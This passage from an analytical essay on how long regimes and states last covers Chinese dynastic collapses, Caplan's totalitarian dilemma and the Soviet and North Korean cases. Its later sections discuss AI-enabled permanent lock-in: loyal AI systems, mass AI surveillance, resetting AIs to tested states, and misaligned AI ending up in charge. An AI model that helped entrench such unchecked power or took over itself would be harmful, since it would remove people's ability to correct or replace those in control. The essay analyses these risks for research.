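A dynasty is closer to what this literature means by a regime, and the causes of dynastic collapse are more mixed. *Climate shocks, dynastic cycles, and nomadic conquests*, an Oxford University Press blog post about Chen's study, counts at least eight nomadic conquests in China between 221 BC and 1911. Gao and colleagues list 68 collapses from AD 1 onwards. Dividing eight by 68 gives a share of about 12%.

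The 12% figure is probably much too low. The 68 include many small kingdoms that existed side by side while China was divided, and other Chinese states conquered some of them. The kingdom of Min, for example, fell to its neighbour Southern Tang in 945. A historian of China may see such annexations as steps towards reunification, but for the court of Min this one was a foreign invasion. The simulation of agrarian states discussed earlier treats every annexation as external, and in it neighbours end 70% of states. Neither 12% nor 70% is a reliable estimate of the share for regimes, because that would require a cause for each ending, which the largest dataset doesn't include.

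### Do states weaken with age?

That dataset, MOROS, covers more than 440 states. It includes only states with an apparatus that could impose rules, authority that didn't depend on one ruler's charisma, and continuous control of a territory larger than a single city. Kemp takes its dates from rough agreement among experts, so the Roman Republic's change into an empire can count as an ending, just as a complete collapse of government does. CSER also has a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Kemp has marked the Chinese dynastic changes that came from coups or internal warlords, but for most states the dates don't distinguish conquest from collapse.

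Scheffer and colleagues therefore asked whether a state's risk of ending changes with age, which can be tested using only dates. If the risk is constant, lifespans should follow a particular distribution, with many short lives and a long tail. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that they compared this distribution with the premodern states in MOROS and with 291 polities from Seshat, a separate historical database. In both, the risk rose over about two centuries and then levelled off, as described in the first section. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman had found a constant risk, but Kemp notes that it covered only 42 empires and stopped at AD 600.

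The early rise may be partly an effect of MOROS's entry rules, which leave out states that depended on a charismatic founder. Those states were probably the most likely to end early, so excluding them may make young states look safer than they were. The levelling-off could mean that old states stop becoming weaker, or that the fragile states had already ended and the remaining ones were unusually durable from the start.

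Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states weaken through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich the elite at everyone else's expense. These problems are all internal, but a state weakened by them may still fall to a neighbour, and its lifespan alone doesn't show whether it did.

In his study of China, Chen finds that nomads were more likely to conquer a Chinese dynasty the older it was relative to their own regime. Oxford University Press gives the example of the Northern Song, which shared its climate with three nomadic regimes, the Liao, the Western Xia and the Jin. Only the Jin, the youngest of the three, conquered it. In a 2012 working paper, Chen reports that relative age also has an effect when he extends the analysis to world history. Age is only a proxy for weakness, and the Chinese sample contains only a handful of conquests. If Chen is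 right, internal decline may have strongly influenced when foreign attacks succeeded.

### Separating a trigger from a weakness

A trigger, such as a drought or an invasion, sets off a collapse when an underlying weakness in the state allows it to. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure both and look at cases where the trigger occurred but the state survived.

Chen does this by including drought alongside the relative age of the two regimes. Drought made conquest more likely, which he explains by the nomads' dependence on pasture and their need to attack farmers to survive. Bai and Kung (2011), in *Climate Shocks and Sino-nomadic Conflict*, found a similar pattern over more than two thousand years, with raids becoming less frequent as rainfall increased. The mechanism is less certain than the correlation, because drought also ruins Chinese harvests and reduces tax revenue, so a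 dry decade could have helped the nomads by weakening the defenders. Chen found no robust effect of snow, frost or unusual temperatures, which is a reason not to generalise from drought to all bad weather.

The attacker's form of government may also matter. *Climate Shocks, Political Institutions, and Nomadic Invasions in Early Modern East Asia* argues that centralised societies are more likely to respond to a harsh climate with organised plunder, because they can mobilise more resources for war. In moderate conditions they have little reason to raid, since they can collect taxes regularly. If so, whether a drought leads a neighbour to invade could depend on how centralised that neighbour is.

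Gao and colleagues offer the most detailed attempt to separate trigger from weakness. They compared their 68 collapses with 156 eruptions that had left sulphate in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. Large eruptions can cool the summer and weaken the monsoon, so crops suffer from cold and drought together. In 62 of the 68 cases, at least one eruption occurred between ten years before the collapse and two years after it. (The two extra years allow for errors in dating.)

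Eruptions were common enough that many of these matches could be coincidences. If the 156 eruptions had fallen at random over the period, about 44 of the 68 collapses would still have had one nearby. The actual count was about 18 higher, and that excess, roughly a quarter of all the collapses, is a better first guess at how often eruptions made a difference. Gao and colleagues scattered the collapse dates at random 10,000 times and found an association as strong as the real one in only about 5 of those trials. The real association disappeared when they looked only at eruptions 11 to 25 years before a collapse, so any effect seems to have come within a decade.

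The study used warfare as its measure of existing stress, with a yearly count from 850 to 1911, a period with 25 collapses. War had usually been frequent for years before the collapses with few eruptions, but it had been closer to normal before those with many, rising sharply only in the year of the collapse. For the collapses, the rank correlation between the size of the volcanic shock and the amount of war in the previous eleven years was −0.41. It was only −0.07 for years without a collapse, so eruptions did not simply suppress war in general. We would expect this pattern if a long period of war and a large eruption could each push a dynasty towards collapse.

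The pattern is clearest at the extremes. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 after more warfare than preceded any of the other 24 collapses, and with no detectable eruption. The Western Liao fell in 1211 after a substantial volcanic shock and much less war. The Ming fit the pattern less neatly because a major eruption in 1641 came when war was already frequent.

Gao and colleagues call a small eruption in a troubled period an "ultimate" cause and a large one in a quiet period a "proximate" cause. These labels are confusing because historians normally call the last blow the proximate cause and the underlying weakness the ultimate one. In the Eos article *Did Volcanoes Accelerate the Fall of Chinese Dynasties*, Francis Ludlow, who co-wrote the study, describes a small eruption in a troubled period as "a final nail in the coffin".

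The study's count of wars combines rebellions with invasions, so it can't isolate internal weakness. Some collapses also came close together. Min fell in 945 and the Later Jin in 946, so almost the same thirteen years of eruptions count for both. If the random trials spread such clusters apart, they would understate the likelihood that the association is due to chance.

Many of the largest eruptions, including Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 and Tambora in 1815, were not followed by the fall of a dynasty within a plausible time. Fan Ka Wai, a historian who was not involved in the study, told Eos that an eruption could just as well come while a dynasty was flourishing. That is a good objection to treating eruptions as sufficient causes, which Gao and colleagues don't do. They say a shock can bring down a dynasty only if its politics or economy is already vulnerable.

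Researchers can sometimes detect a society's weakness before the final shock by measuring how quickly it recovers from smaller ones. *Resilience* describes Pueblo maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States, who suffered crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. Slower recovery suggests that a society is becoming less resilient to any kind of shock, but very few premodern states left records good enough to measure it.

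### When two causes produce one ending

A state can end only once, so a dataset that records causes usually gives it a single one. The Later Jin fell soon after heavy volcanic activity, but a Khitan army took the capital. One researcher could count this as a climate shock and another as a conquest, and both would be right. Similarly, Svolik attributes Qaddafi's fall to a popular uprising, but NATO aircraft had bombed his forces for seven months.

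These choices matter because they change the estimated benefit of removing internal threats. In a hypothetical record of 100 fallen states, revolts alone end 30, conquerors defeat 30 that were stable, and conquerors defeat the other 40 during a revolt. A researcher who classifies each case by its final blow would attribute 70 endings to outsiders. By the 1/*p* rule from the first section, removing internal threats would then make states last about 1.4 times as long. But if the conquerors would never have attacked the 40 without a revolt, only 30 endings would have happened without internal threats, and states would last about 3.3 times as long.

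More cases coded the same way would not settle which answer is right, because a list of dates with one cause each fits equally well whether the threats are independent or revolts invite invasion. A researcher would need to know what was happening inside each state before the attack, and how often similar states had revolts that no neighbour exploited.

A simulation can remove outside threats while keeping internal ones. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* does roughly this with small, isolated states that start with low populations, and they collapse from internal causes after about 500 years. Later states in the model start with larger populations and last only about 200 years. These results follow from the model's assumptions about population and elites, and there have been few isolated states in history to check them against.

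### What would remain if internal threats disappeared?

By the same rule, Svolik's dictators could expect about 19 times as long before anyone forced them out if foreign intervention were the only way to remove them by force and the risks were constant and independent. Fazal's sovereign states would gain almost no time, because her definition already excludes almost every internal ending.

A regime that wanted to be permanent would have to worry about both results. It could protect itself completely from coups and still disappear if another state conquered its territory. The great gain in Svolik's data is therefore against only one group of dangers, and the dangers to the state itself would limit how long the regime could last. This is easy to overlook if we consider only the period since 1945, when states have seldom died.

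These shares don't show how long a regime is likely to last. Foreigners removed 5% of fallen dictators, but to find how often they did so per year, we would have to divide the 16 cases by the total years that all dictators spent in office, including those who died of natural causes. Even then, the result would be an average for rulers who also faced plots and uprisings at home. Removing those threats could change the risk from outside, for instance if neighbours became frightened and attacked sooner.

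Conquest has been very rare since 1945, but the period is too short to show that the outside risk is low enough for a state to last a million years. Even if 200 states had gone 80 years without a single conquest, that would be only 16,000 years of experience in total. If the true risk were 1 in 5,300 a year for each state, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no conquests in that time. By the calculation in the first section, a 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a total risk of about one in ten million a year, nearly 2,000 times lower. To demonstrate a risk that low, 200 states would have to go about 150,000 years without a conquest.

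Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats every state as a separate test. If Fazal is right about American support for the norm against conquest, all 200 states have relied on the same protection and could lose it at once. The post-war record is then closer to one 80-year observation than to 16,000 separate ones.

The counts probably also miss much of what outsiders do. If a government abandons its programme because its rivals have become richer, the state keeps its independence, and its leader may leave office constitutionally. Fazal would then record no state death, and Svolik would record no removal.

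## Does foreign competition change regimes without war?

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989 and in the Soviet Union in 1991, although no foreign army had attacked them. Two of the channels listed in the first section, a rival's example and its faster growth, can change a regime without war. Caplan connected the two in his 2005 post and gives the full argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

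### Caplan's dilemma

The argument concerns totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people think and behave, rather than ordinary dictatorships, which mainly want to stay in power. Caplan starts from an odd feature of the record. Communist rule was most secure when it performed worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and ruled until they died, while reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. He infers that such governments fall when new leaders become unwilling to go on paying the price of the system in lives and wealth. The dilemma then follows in four steps:

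1. Founders die, so the regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders is as committed as the last.
2. Senior officials see more of the outside world than anyone else in the country. If people in freer countries are plainly richer and happier, some officials will lose faith, and one of them may reach the top.
3. The regime can prevent this by cutting off foreign contact. But it is poor at inventing things for itself, and in isolation it can't borrow inventions either.
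4. Its neighbours keep growing until they can remove it at little risk to themselves.

Caplan thinks isolation could extend a regime's life by a few generations at most. Ordinary dictatorships face a much weaker version of the problem. Many of them provide a reasonable standard of living, so a trip abroad only mildly demoralises their officials, and they can trade with other countries and learn from them without much risk. The pressure also depends on how people live in neighbouring countries. The three superstates in Orwell's *1984* are equally miserable, so seeing another one would give officials no reason to doubt their own system.

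Caplan admits the evidence is thin, because the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they amount to a single observation. 80,000 Hours would like further analysis and testing of his argument. The late Soviet Union and North Korea are the obvious places to start.

### Did the West's example end Soviet communism?

Several of the people who dismantled the Soviet system had visited or lived in the West. Mikhail Gorbachev toured Western Europe as a party official in the 1970s and later recalled wondering why Soviet citizens lived worse. Alexander Yakovlev, his chief ally in relaxing censorship, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Boris Yeltsin wrote that a visit to a Texas supermarket in 1989 filled him with despair for his own people, although he was already a critic of the party leadership.

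Foreign example also affected ordinary citizens. An essay on world government from the Cato Institute gives foreign example an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and suggests that the example of democratisation in Spain and Portugal probably helped democracy spread in Latin America during the 1980s and 1990s. The essay also stresses "foot voting", or moving to a better-governed country. Roughly three million East Germans had gone west before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and tens of thousands more left within weeks of Hungary opening its border with Austria in 1989. Emigration is a separate channel from Caplan's, because it deprives a government of workers even if its leaders never waver.

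Other writers attribute the Soviet collapse mainly to the economy. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, blame central planning. They say the planners struggled to direct labour and capital to their best uses, so the economy stagnated and then collapsed. Growth had slowed, and a fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s cut export earnings. Yet Soviet citizens had been far poorer in 1950, when the party's hold on power was secure.

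By 1985, the Soviet economy's main failure was that it had not kept up with the West in living standards or advanced technology. Economic failure and foreign competition are therefore partly the same cause. With the same economy but no rivals, the Soviet Union would have had no richer country to be compared with, and much less need for armed forces that, by most Western estimates, took more than a tenth of national output.

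Nationalism explains the form of the Soviet collapse better than its timing. It is the main reason the Soviet Union broke into fifteen states instead of just changing its government. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and more than 90% of voters in Ukraine chose it in December 1991. But Stalin had also faced armed nationalists in both places, and he crushed them. By 1990, Moscow was less willing to use that much force.

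This gives a large role to Gorbachev, who allowed open criticism and contested elections and did not send troops to save his allies in 1989. Caplan himself says that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could have avoided the collapse by considering only hard-liners for the leadership in 1985. If so, foreign example did not make the collapse inevitable, but it may have made it more likely by reducing the number of committed candidates. Old age also reduced that number, since few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left. Khrushchev had also demoralised believers by attacking Stalin's record, which he knew about without learning it from the West.

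In China, by comparison, leaders had been travelling abroad for a decade by 1989, and Deng Xiaoping had toured the United States. When mass protests filled Beijing that spring, they sent in the army and kept power. So two communist parties that knew a lot about the West made opposite decisions in the same year. Foreign example seems to have greatly changed both governments' policies but had much less effect on whether the party survived.

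### Why has North Korea survived?

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. South Korea's central bank estimates that the average income in the North is less than a twentieth of that in the South. Kim Jong Un, the founder's grandson, went to school in Switzerland, which on Caplan's account made him exactly the kind of successor a totalitarian regime should fear.

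Hereditary succession may be part of the explanation. One contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* argues that a dictator eliminates anyone almost as ruthless as himself, so an ordinary successor tends to be milder. A ruling family might avoid this by raising an heir to be equally brutal. Another, Alcorn, questions whether kinship helps select for effective brutality, but allows that a founder might trust a son enough to teach it to him.

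An heir's interests matter as well as his character. Many Soviet officials did well out of reform and became presidents or business owners. A Kim could not expect the same. South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula, so the North's officials have reason to think that a collapse would end with the South absorbing them, as West Germany absorbed East Germany. Living beside a richer neighbour, they may therefore come to believe both that their system is worse and that abandoning it would be too dangerous. Caplan's second step needs the extra condition that leaders who lose faith expect a tolerable life after reform.

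His fourth step hasn't happened either. North Korea has fallen far behind, but its nuclear weapons, its artillery within range of Seoul and its Chinese support make it dangerous to attack. A state can deter its rivals without matching their whole economies. Caplan notes that Stalin developed nuclear weapons with amazing speed by making them the top priority of a poor economy.

Communist Albania, the other "hermit kingdom" that Caplan mentions, had no such protection and fared worse. It broke with the Soviet Union and then with China, and had almost no allies when its founder, Enver Hoxha, died in 1985. The party allowed opposition after student protests in December 1990 and lost power in 1992, without a neighbour having to overwhelm the country. News of the revolutions elsewhere in Eastern Europe had reached Albania despite its isolation, partly through Italian television.

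The two hermit states had very different results, and North Korea has not yet outlived the few generations that Caplan allows. But it does show that a regime can last a lifetime even when a free neighbour is twenty times richer.

### Competition in Europe and unity in China

The third step of the dilemma assumes that a closed society falls behind. Historians have tested a similar idea on a larger scale by comparing Europe, which stayed divided after the fall of Rome, with China, which repeatedly reunited.

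In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's division was essential to its later growth. Rulers who competed for money and soldiers had to bargain with merchants and towns, and they could not safely ignore a useful invention that a neighbour had adopted. People with unwelcome ideas could move. Columbus, for example, failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and eventually found the money in Spain. When the Ming court ended its great ocean expeditions in the 1430s, the admirals had no other Chinese ruler to approach. Smugglers evaded the court's later bans on private sea trade, but they could not replace a state fleet.

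Like the model of Japan and China described earlier, the one Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng present in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) links political unity to the direction of outside threats. A united empire can tax its people more lightly, so its population grows faster in peacetime. But when its defences fail, there is no other government to contain the damage, and the population falls further. Their evidence on wars, taxes and population broadly fits the model, which suggests that division protects a civilisation against the failure of any one government, whether or not it makes people more inventive.

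Critics of the competition argument have several good counterexamples. India was divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. China's most inventive period was arguably the Song dynasty, which produced gunpowder weapons, movable type and paper money under a single large government. However, the Song also had powerful neighbours throughout, so its example could support either side. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as those of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that accessible coal and American land then gave Europe its lead.

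Industrialisation began only once, so no comparison of this kind can isolate its cause. There is stronger support for the narrower claim that one government can stop a project throughout its territory, while several competing governments usually can't. Even so, a government that stops a project may not suffer for it for centuries. Ming and Qing China suffered little from neglecting sea power until industrial navies appeared off its coast. Defeat then forced the reforms that helped to end the empire.

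Competition doesn't always favour freedom either. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that nearly half the world's population lives under non-democratic rule, and that authoritarian countries' share of world output has been rising, largely because of China. Some of that growth comes from poor countries catching up with richer ones, so it doesn't prove that dictatorships innovate as well as democracies. But it does fit Caplan's view that competition harms a closed totalitarian state much more than a dictatorship that trades and learns. Competition favours whatever helps a state survive, and Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this can be something almost no one would have chosen.

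### What would happen to a polity without rivals?

Some argue that a government without rivals could decay because competition keeps governments efficient, while others argue that it could survive forever despite being inefficient, because competition is what destroys inefficient governments.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson gives reasons why a world government might decay. He observes that some systems, such as the biosphere and industries with many firms, keep innovating, while individual organisms, old software and legal codes become harder to change. Software engineers can restructure a program, as the emperor Justinian's lawyers restructured Roman law, but this usually only postpones its replacement. Hanson leaves open which group global governance belongs to, but suggests that keeping such a government simple and modular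 might help.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson extends the worry from government to culture. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures, and those that adopted harmful customs soon gave way to others through war, famine or disease. Today, he argues, a single elite culture dominates, peace and wealth have weakened selection, and activists change norms faster than anyone can learn which changes work. He expects harmful norms to accumulate, sees low birth rates as the clearest sign of this, and thinks world population and the economy could peak and then decline.

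Hanson does not expect this monoculture to last. If the Amish and the Haredim, two insular religious groups, kept doubling every twenty years, they would dominate the world within a few centuries. A government that had removed every foreign rival could still face new rivals from within its own population.

The economist Mancur Olson proposed an explanation for political decay in *The Rise and Decline of Nations*. According to the blog Isegoria's summary, he argued that the longer a society stays stable within unchanged borders, the more groups organise to win favours for their members, and their bargaining slows every decision. Olson thought defeat in 1945 had cleared away many such groups in Germany and Japan, which helped both economies grow quickly afterwards. A world government would never suffer such a defeat.

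Caplan and the Cato Institute essay make the opposite prediction for a totalitarian world state. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and no richer country would exist to demoralise its officials. Caplan adds that stagnation might help, because a cautious official can apply the rule "Avoid all change" more reliably than he can judge which changes are safe. Tim Worstall, a reader of Caplan's Econlib post, offers ancient Egypt as an example of a state that lasted for millennia with little outside pressure. But Egypt's central government broke down around 2200 BC without a foreign conquest, and later kings restored it, so the monarchy outlasted individual regimes.

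Both sides expect a polity without rivals to perform badly, but they disagree about whether bad performance would eventually end it. Hanson himself cites research that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die, which suggests that an organization can perform worse without becoming more likely to end. Slow growth is a problem for a firm because customers can go elsewhere, which the subjects of a world government could not do.

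To show that a world government would end, Hanson would need evidence that a lack of competition causes decay, and that the decay continues until the government can no longer pay its police or put down a revolt. He later added Scheffer and colleagues' study of ageing states in support, but most of those states had rivals throughout their lives. Their growing fragility shows that competition often fails to prevent decay, but it is weak evidence about what happens without competition. The industry studies he cites concern an "inverted U", in which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition, so more rivalry isn't always better.

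Those who expect persistence would need examples of isolated governments that lasted despite being badly run. The Tokugawa shogunate is perhaps the best candidate, as it survived for two centuries with a tax system it couldn't repair. But that is far shorter than the million years some writers have in mind. A government that avoided making changes would also have to cope with ones it didn't choose, such as new diseases or a colder climate, and its officials might be out of practice at adapting.

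A world government might also create competition inside itself by letting provinces try different policies. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may be a big reason past societies had so much useful competition. A much more capable government could suppress that competition and decay faster, or it could deliberately correct harmful customs. He thinks the outcome would depend on its goals.

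### Would AI remove the penalty for repression?

Twentieth-century governments needed engineers and managers who were well informed and willing to work. Such people are hard to keep ignorant, and many would rather live somewhere freer. This is much of why repression hurt the governments that used it.

AI could weaken both sides of Caplan's dilemma. If AI systems work equally well for any goal, an oppressive state can run as many capable AI researchers as a free one with the same computing power, and none of them will emigrate. If their goals are also stable, they can study foreign societies without coming to prefer them. The state could then learn from its rivals without corrupting its future leaders. Caplan anticipated part of this in 2008, when he suggested that brain scans or genetic tests might one day let a party screen out secret sceptics.

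Goldstein and Salib give a reason to think a centrally planned economy would still be at a disadvantage. They accept that computers can aggregate more information than any human planner, but doubt that AI can replace markets in eliciting it. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they argue that much economic knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words, and they reveal it only by choosing among real products at real prices. On Hayek's stronger view, some of this information doesn't exist until people make those choices, so no planner could collect it in advance.

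This is a better argument against planning than against repression, because a dictatorship can keep markets while it jails its critics. It also concerns how well an economy serves consumers, and a regime that mainly wants weapons and computing power has less need to know what its citizens want to buy. Goldstein and Salib also point out that, where markets work properly, planning can't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But doing as well as a market economy would be enough for a regime that only wants to survive.

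Bad information is a more serious problem. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan blames this partly on people's fear of bringing bad news in a system where criticism looks like disloyalty. An AI adviser need not have this fear, but a ruler who trained it to give welcome answers would still get bad information. He could keep an uncensored system for himself and give the public a censored one. But he would then have to trust an adviser that knew everything he had forbidden others to say, and the officials who entered its data might still falsify their reports.

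How much this matters depends on how long growth continues, because even a small penalty compounds. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows at 3% a year while censorship holds the other to 2%. After a century the freer economy would be about 2.7 times as large. South Korea's lead over the North suggests that a regime can survive a much bigger gap. After five centuries the ratio would be about 130, but neither economy could keep growing at such rates indefinitely. Once essentially every important technology had been invented, a state known as technological maturity, slower innovation would no longer put a country further behind. An oppressive regime that had survived until then would have escaped much of the economic pressure that Caplan describes.

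## Could a single world power last indefinitely?

A government that ruled the whole world could not fall behind a richer neighbour or be invaded by a foreign army. A natural disaster, a failure of its own systems, or a rival that arose inside its territory could still bring it down. Several writers think AI could protect it from all three for millions of years if it began with a monopoly of power.

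In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton doesn't have to be a government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that stays in the background and enforces a few rules, and a moral code so widely shared that it coordinates everyone's behaviour.

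A singleton can by definition defeat every threat, so calling a government a singleton comes close to assuming that it is secure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from a weaker assumption in Forethought's report on lock-in. Their "dominant institution" has uncontested military and economic power, at least for a time. It can produce any number of AI systems that remain loyal, and it tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible. They argue that such an institution could make a temporary lead permanent.

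### How a temporary lead could become permanent

The argument has five steps:

1. One institution holds military and economic power that nobody can contest.
2. Loyal AI systems carry out every task it needs to survive, from commanding its forces to producing energy.
3. It keeps copies of its software, its records and whatever else it would need to rebuild in many places, so only a worldwide event could destroy it.
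4. Its loyal AI systems far outnumber both humans and disloyal AI systems, so it can afford to watch anyone who might threaten it.
5. It uses this surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space it doesn't control.

The second step removes a weakness of every past government, which is that soldiers, engineers and tax collectors could bring it down by refusing to work. If AGI did all their jobs, discontented people could harm the institution only by attacking it, and the surveillance would have to detect any attack while they were still preparing it.

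Copying protects information well. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. An institution could preserve an AI system this way, including its understanding of what the founders wanted. MacAskill imagines a world power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and periodically reloads the original version to check that its successors still follow the constitution. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution.

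Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at today's prices. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting enough hardware to match a human brain, on one estimate of the brain's computing power, cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or nearly $90,000 a year. Using that much hardware to watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and AGI could make the world much richer. A thousandfold fall in price would bring the cost to about $90 per person a year.

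They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone. It would mainly have to control very destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel, and any civilisation might have to control the weapons anyway to avoid imminent destruction. It would have little reason to censor ideas, because people who changed their minds still couldn't threaten it. The hardest thing to watch would be an AI system more capable than the watcher, because the watcher might not understand what the system was doing. The institution might therefore have to ban any AI better than its own for as long as it wanted to last.

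### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden and colleagues begin by assuming only that a large enough part of the world could set up such an institution if it wanted to. Whether one country could reach the same position alone, by leading in AI, is a separate question.

The other large assumption is that the institution's AI would be loyal. Nobody has yet solved "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has solved it when they discuss hostile outsiders. Elsewhere they argue that the institution would face an easier version than AI developers do now. It would need only human-level AI, it could tolerate small errors in the values it passed on, and it could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban AI systems that would otherwise outcompete its own.

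A country gains that last advantage only after it becomes dominant. While it is still racing its rivals, it can't ban their systems, so it must either solve the harder version of the problem or win with AI that it doesn't fully control. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, in which case ordinary politics would not return.

Even loyal AI systems might change as they learn. An institution could limit this by resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to many copies with slightly different backgrounds. At the extreme, it could forbid new philosophy and technology so that its AI systems never faced a question their original values didn't cover. Most people would consider that a terrible loss, but a regime that cared only about survival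 might accept it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and are somewhat less certain about loyal AI. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could last that long without any growth or progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. These judgements are only about whether someone could build such a society, not whether anyone will.

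### Natural disasters after AGI

If the natural risk to humanity stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century, the chance of surviving a million years would be (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of surviving ten million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

A disaster can end a government while leaving most people alive, as eruptions may have done to several Chinese dynasties, so Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 is too low for a government that depends on harvests and human officials. It may be much too high for one that runs on AI, because disasters would mostly threaten humans in ways that don't affect machines.

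The largest natural risks come from asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions and pandemics. An AI system can't catch a disease, and although it could catch a computer virus, Finnveden and colleagues argue that such viruses would rarely evolve by themselves, since error correction would remove nearly all the copying mistakes on which biological evolution depends. Asteroids, comets and eruptions become worldwide disasters mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight for years and kills plants and the animals that eat them. An institution with nuclear power, or several years of stored energy, could keep running without sunlight.

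A big enough asteroid would melt the Earth's surface, and an energy reserve wouldn't help against that. But even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. Much larger asteroids are far rarer, and future technology could probably find and deflect them. If all these protections together cut the risk to a hundredth of Ord's figure, the chance of surviving a million years would rise from 37% to 99%.

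A world power might also handle asteroid-deflection technology more safely than rival states would. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites Carl Sagan's argument that a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction unless global institutions first created trust between countries. A government able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. An institution that alone owned such a system would have less reason to use it as a weapon.

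This protection conflicts with the most extreme way of preserving values, which is to stop all technological change. An institution that did this too early might never build the defences it needed. It would also eventually have to leave the Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes. A few million years of stagnation would be much less dangerous, provided the institution already had energy supplies and backups.

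An AI-run institution could even outlive everyone it was set up to govern. Its values would then have lasted, but few of its founders would have wanted that kind of permanence.

### What a centralised system could lose at once

Copies protect against accidents that strike one place at a time. Suppose each of ten data centres has an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, so the chance of losing all ten that year is 1 in 10^20. But if they all run the same software, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses a flaw in it to disable every centre, the institution's annual risk of losing them all is at least 1 in 10,000, however many it builds. It would then last at most 10,000 years on average.

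Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could defend itself. They suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide problems under centralised power but not in a more decentralised world. Today, an attack that disabled one government would leave nearly two hundred others working. Bostrom similarly argues that if a singleton governs badly, the whole civilisation suffers.

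An institution could run several kinds of software on several kinds of hardware, so that no single flaw affected them all. But this variety creates a danger, because parts of the institution that interpret its goals separately may slowly come to disagree and become rivals. Finnveden and colleagues think a complex set of goals would favour central interpretation, and suggest using several interpreting systems that settle their differences before anyone acts. That would help against a mistake in one system, but not against an attacker who could reach all of them.

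Physical supply could fail at a single point too. Backups of an AI system are useless without machines to run them, and the machines eventually wear out. Most of the world's advanced chips now come from Taiwan, so an institution that copied its software to every continent would still be vulnerable if it couldn't replace the factories there. A severe solar storm might damage power grids on several continents at once. An institution with complete economic control could prepare for both risks, but it would have to duplicate a whole industrial economy, which is much harder than copying software.

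### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't have to solve all these problems at once. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", introduced in the first section, it could use each period of security to prepare for a longer one. Whether it could last indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls.

Suppose a new world government has a 1% annual risk of ending, and this risk falls smoothly, halving every 50 years. After *t* years the annual hazard is 0.01 × 2^(−*t*/50). Adding up the hazard over all future time gives 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance of never ending is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. Most of the danger comes early, with a 42% chance of ending in the first century. If the government survives for two centuries, its chance of never ending rises to about 96%.

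| Starting at 1% a year, the risk | Total hazard over all time | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 25 years | 0.36 | 70% |
| Halves every 50 years | 0.72 | 49% |
| Halves every 100 years | 1.44 | 24% |
| Halves every 200 years | 2.89 | 6% |
| Stays at 1% | No limit | 0% |

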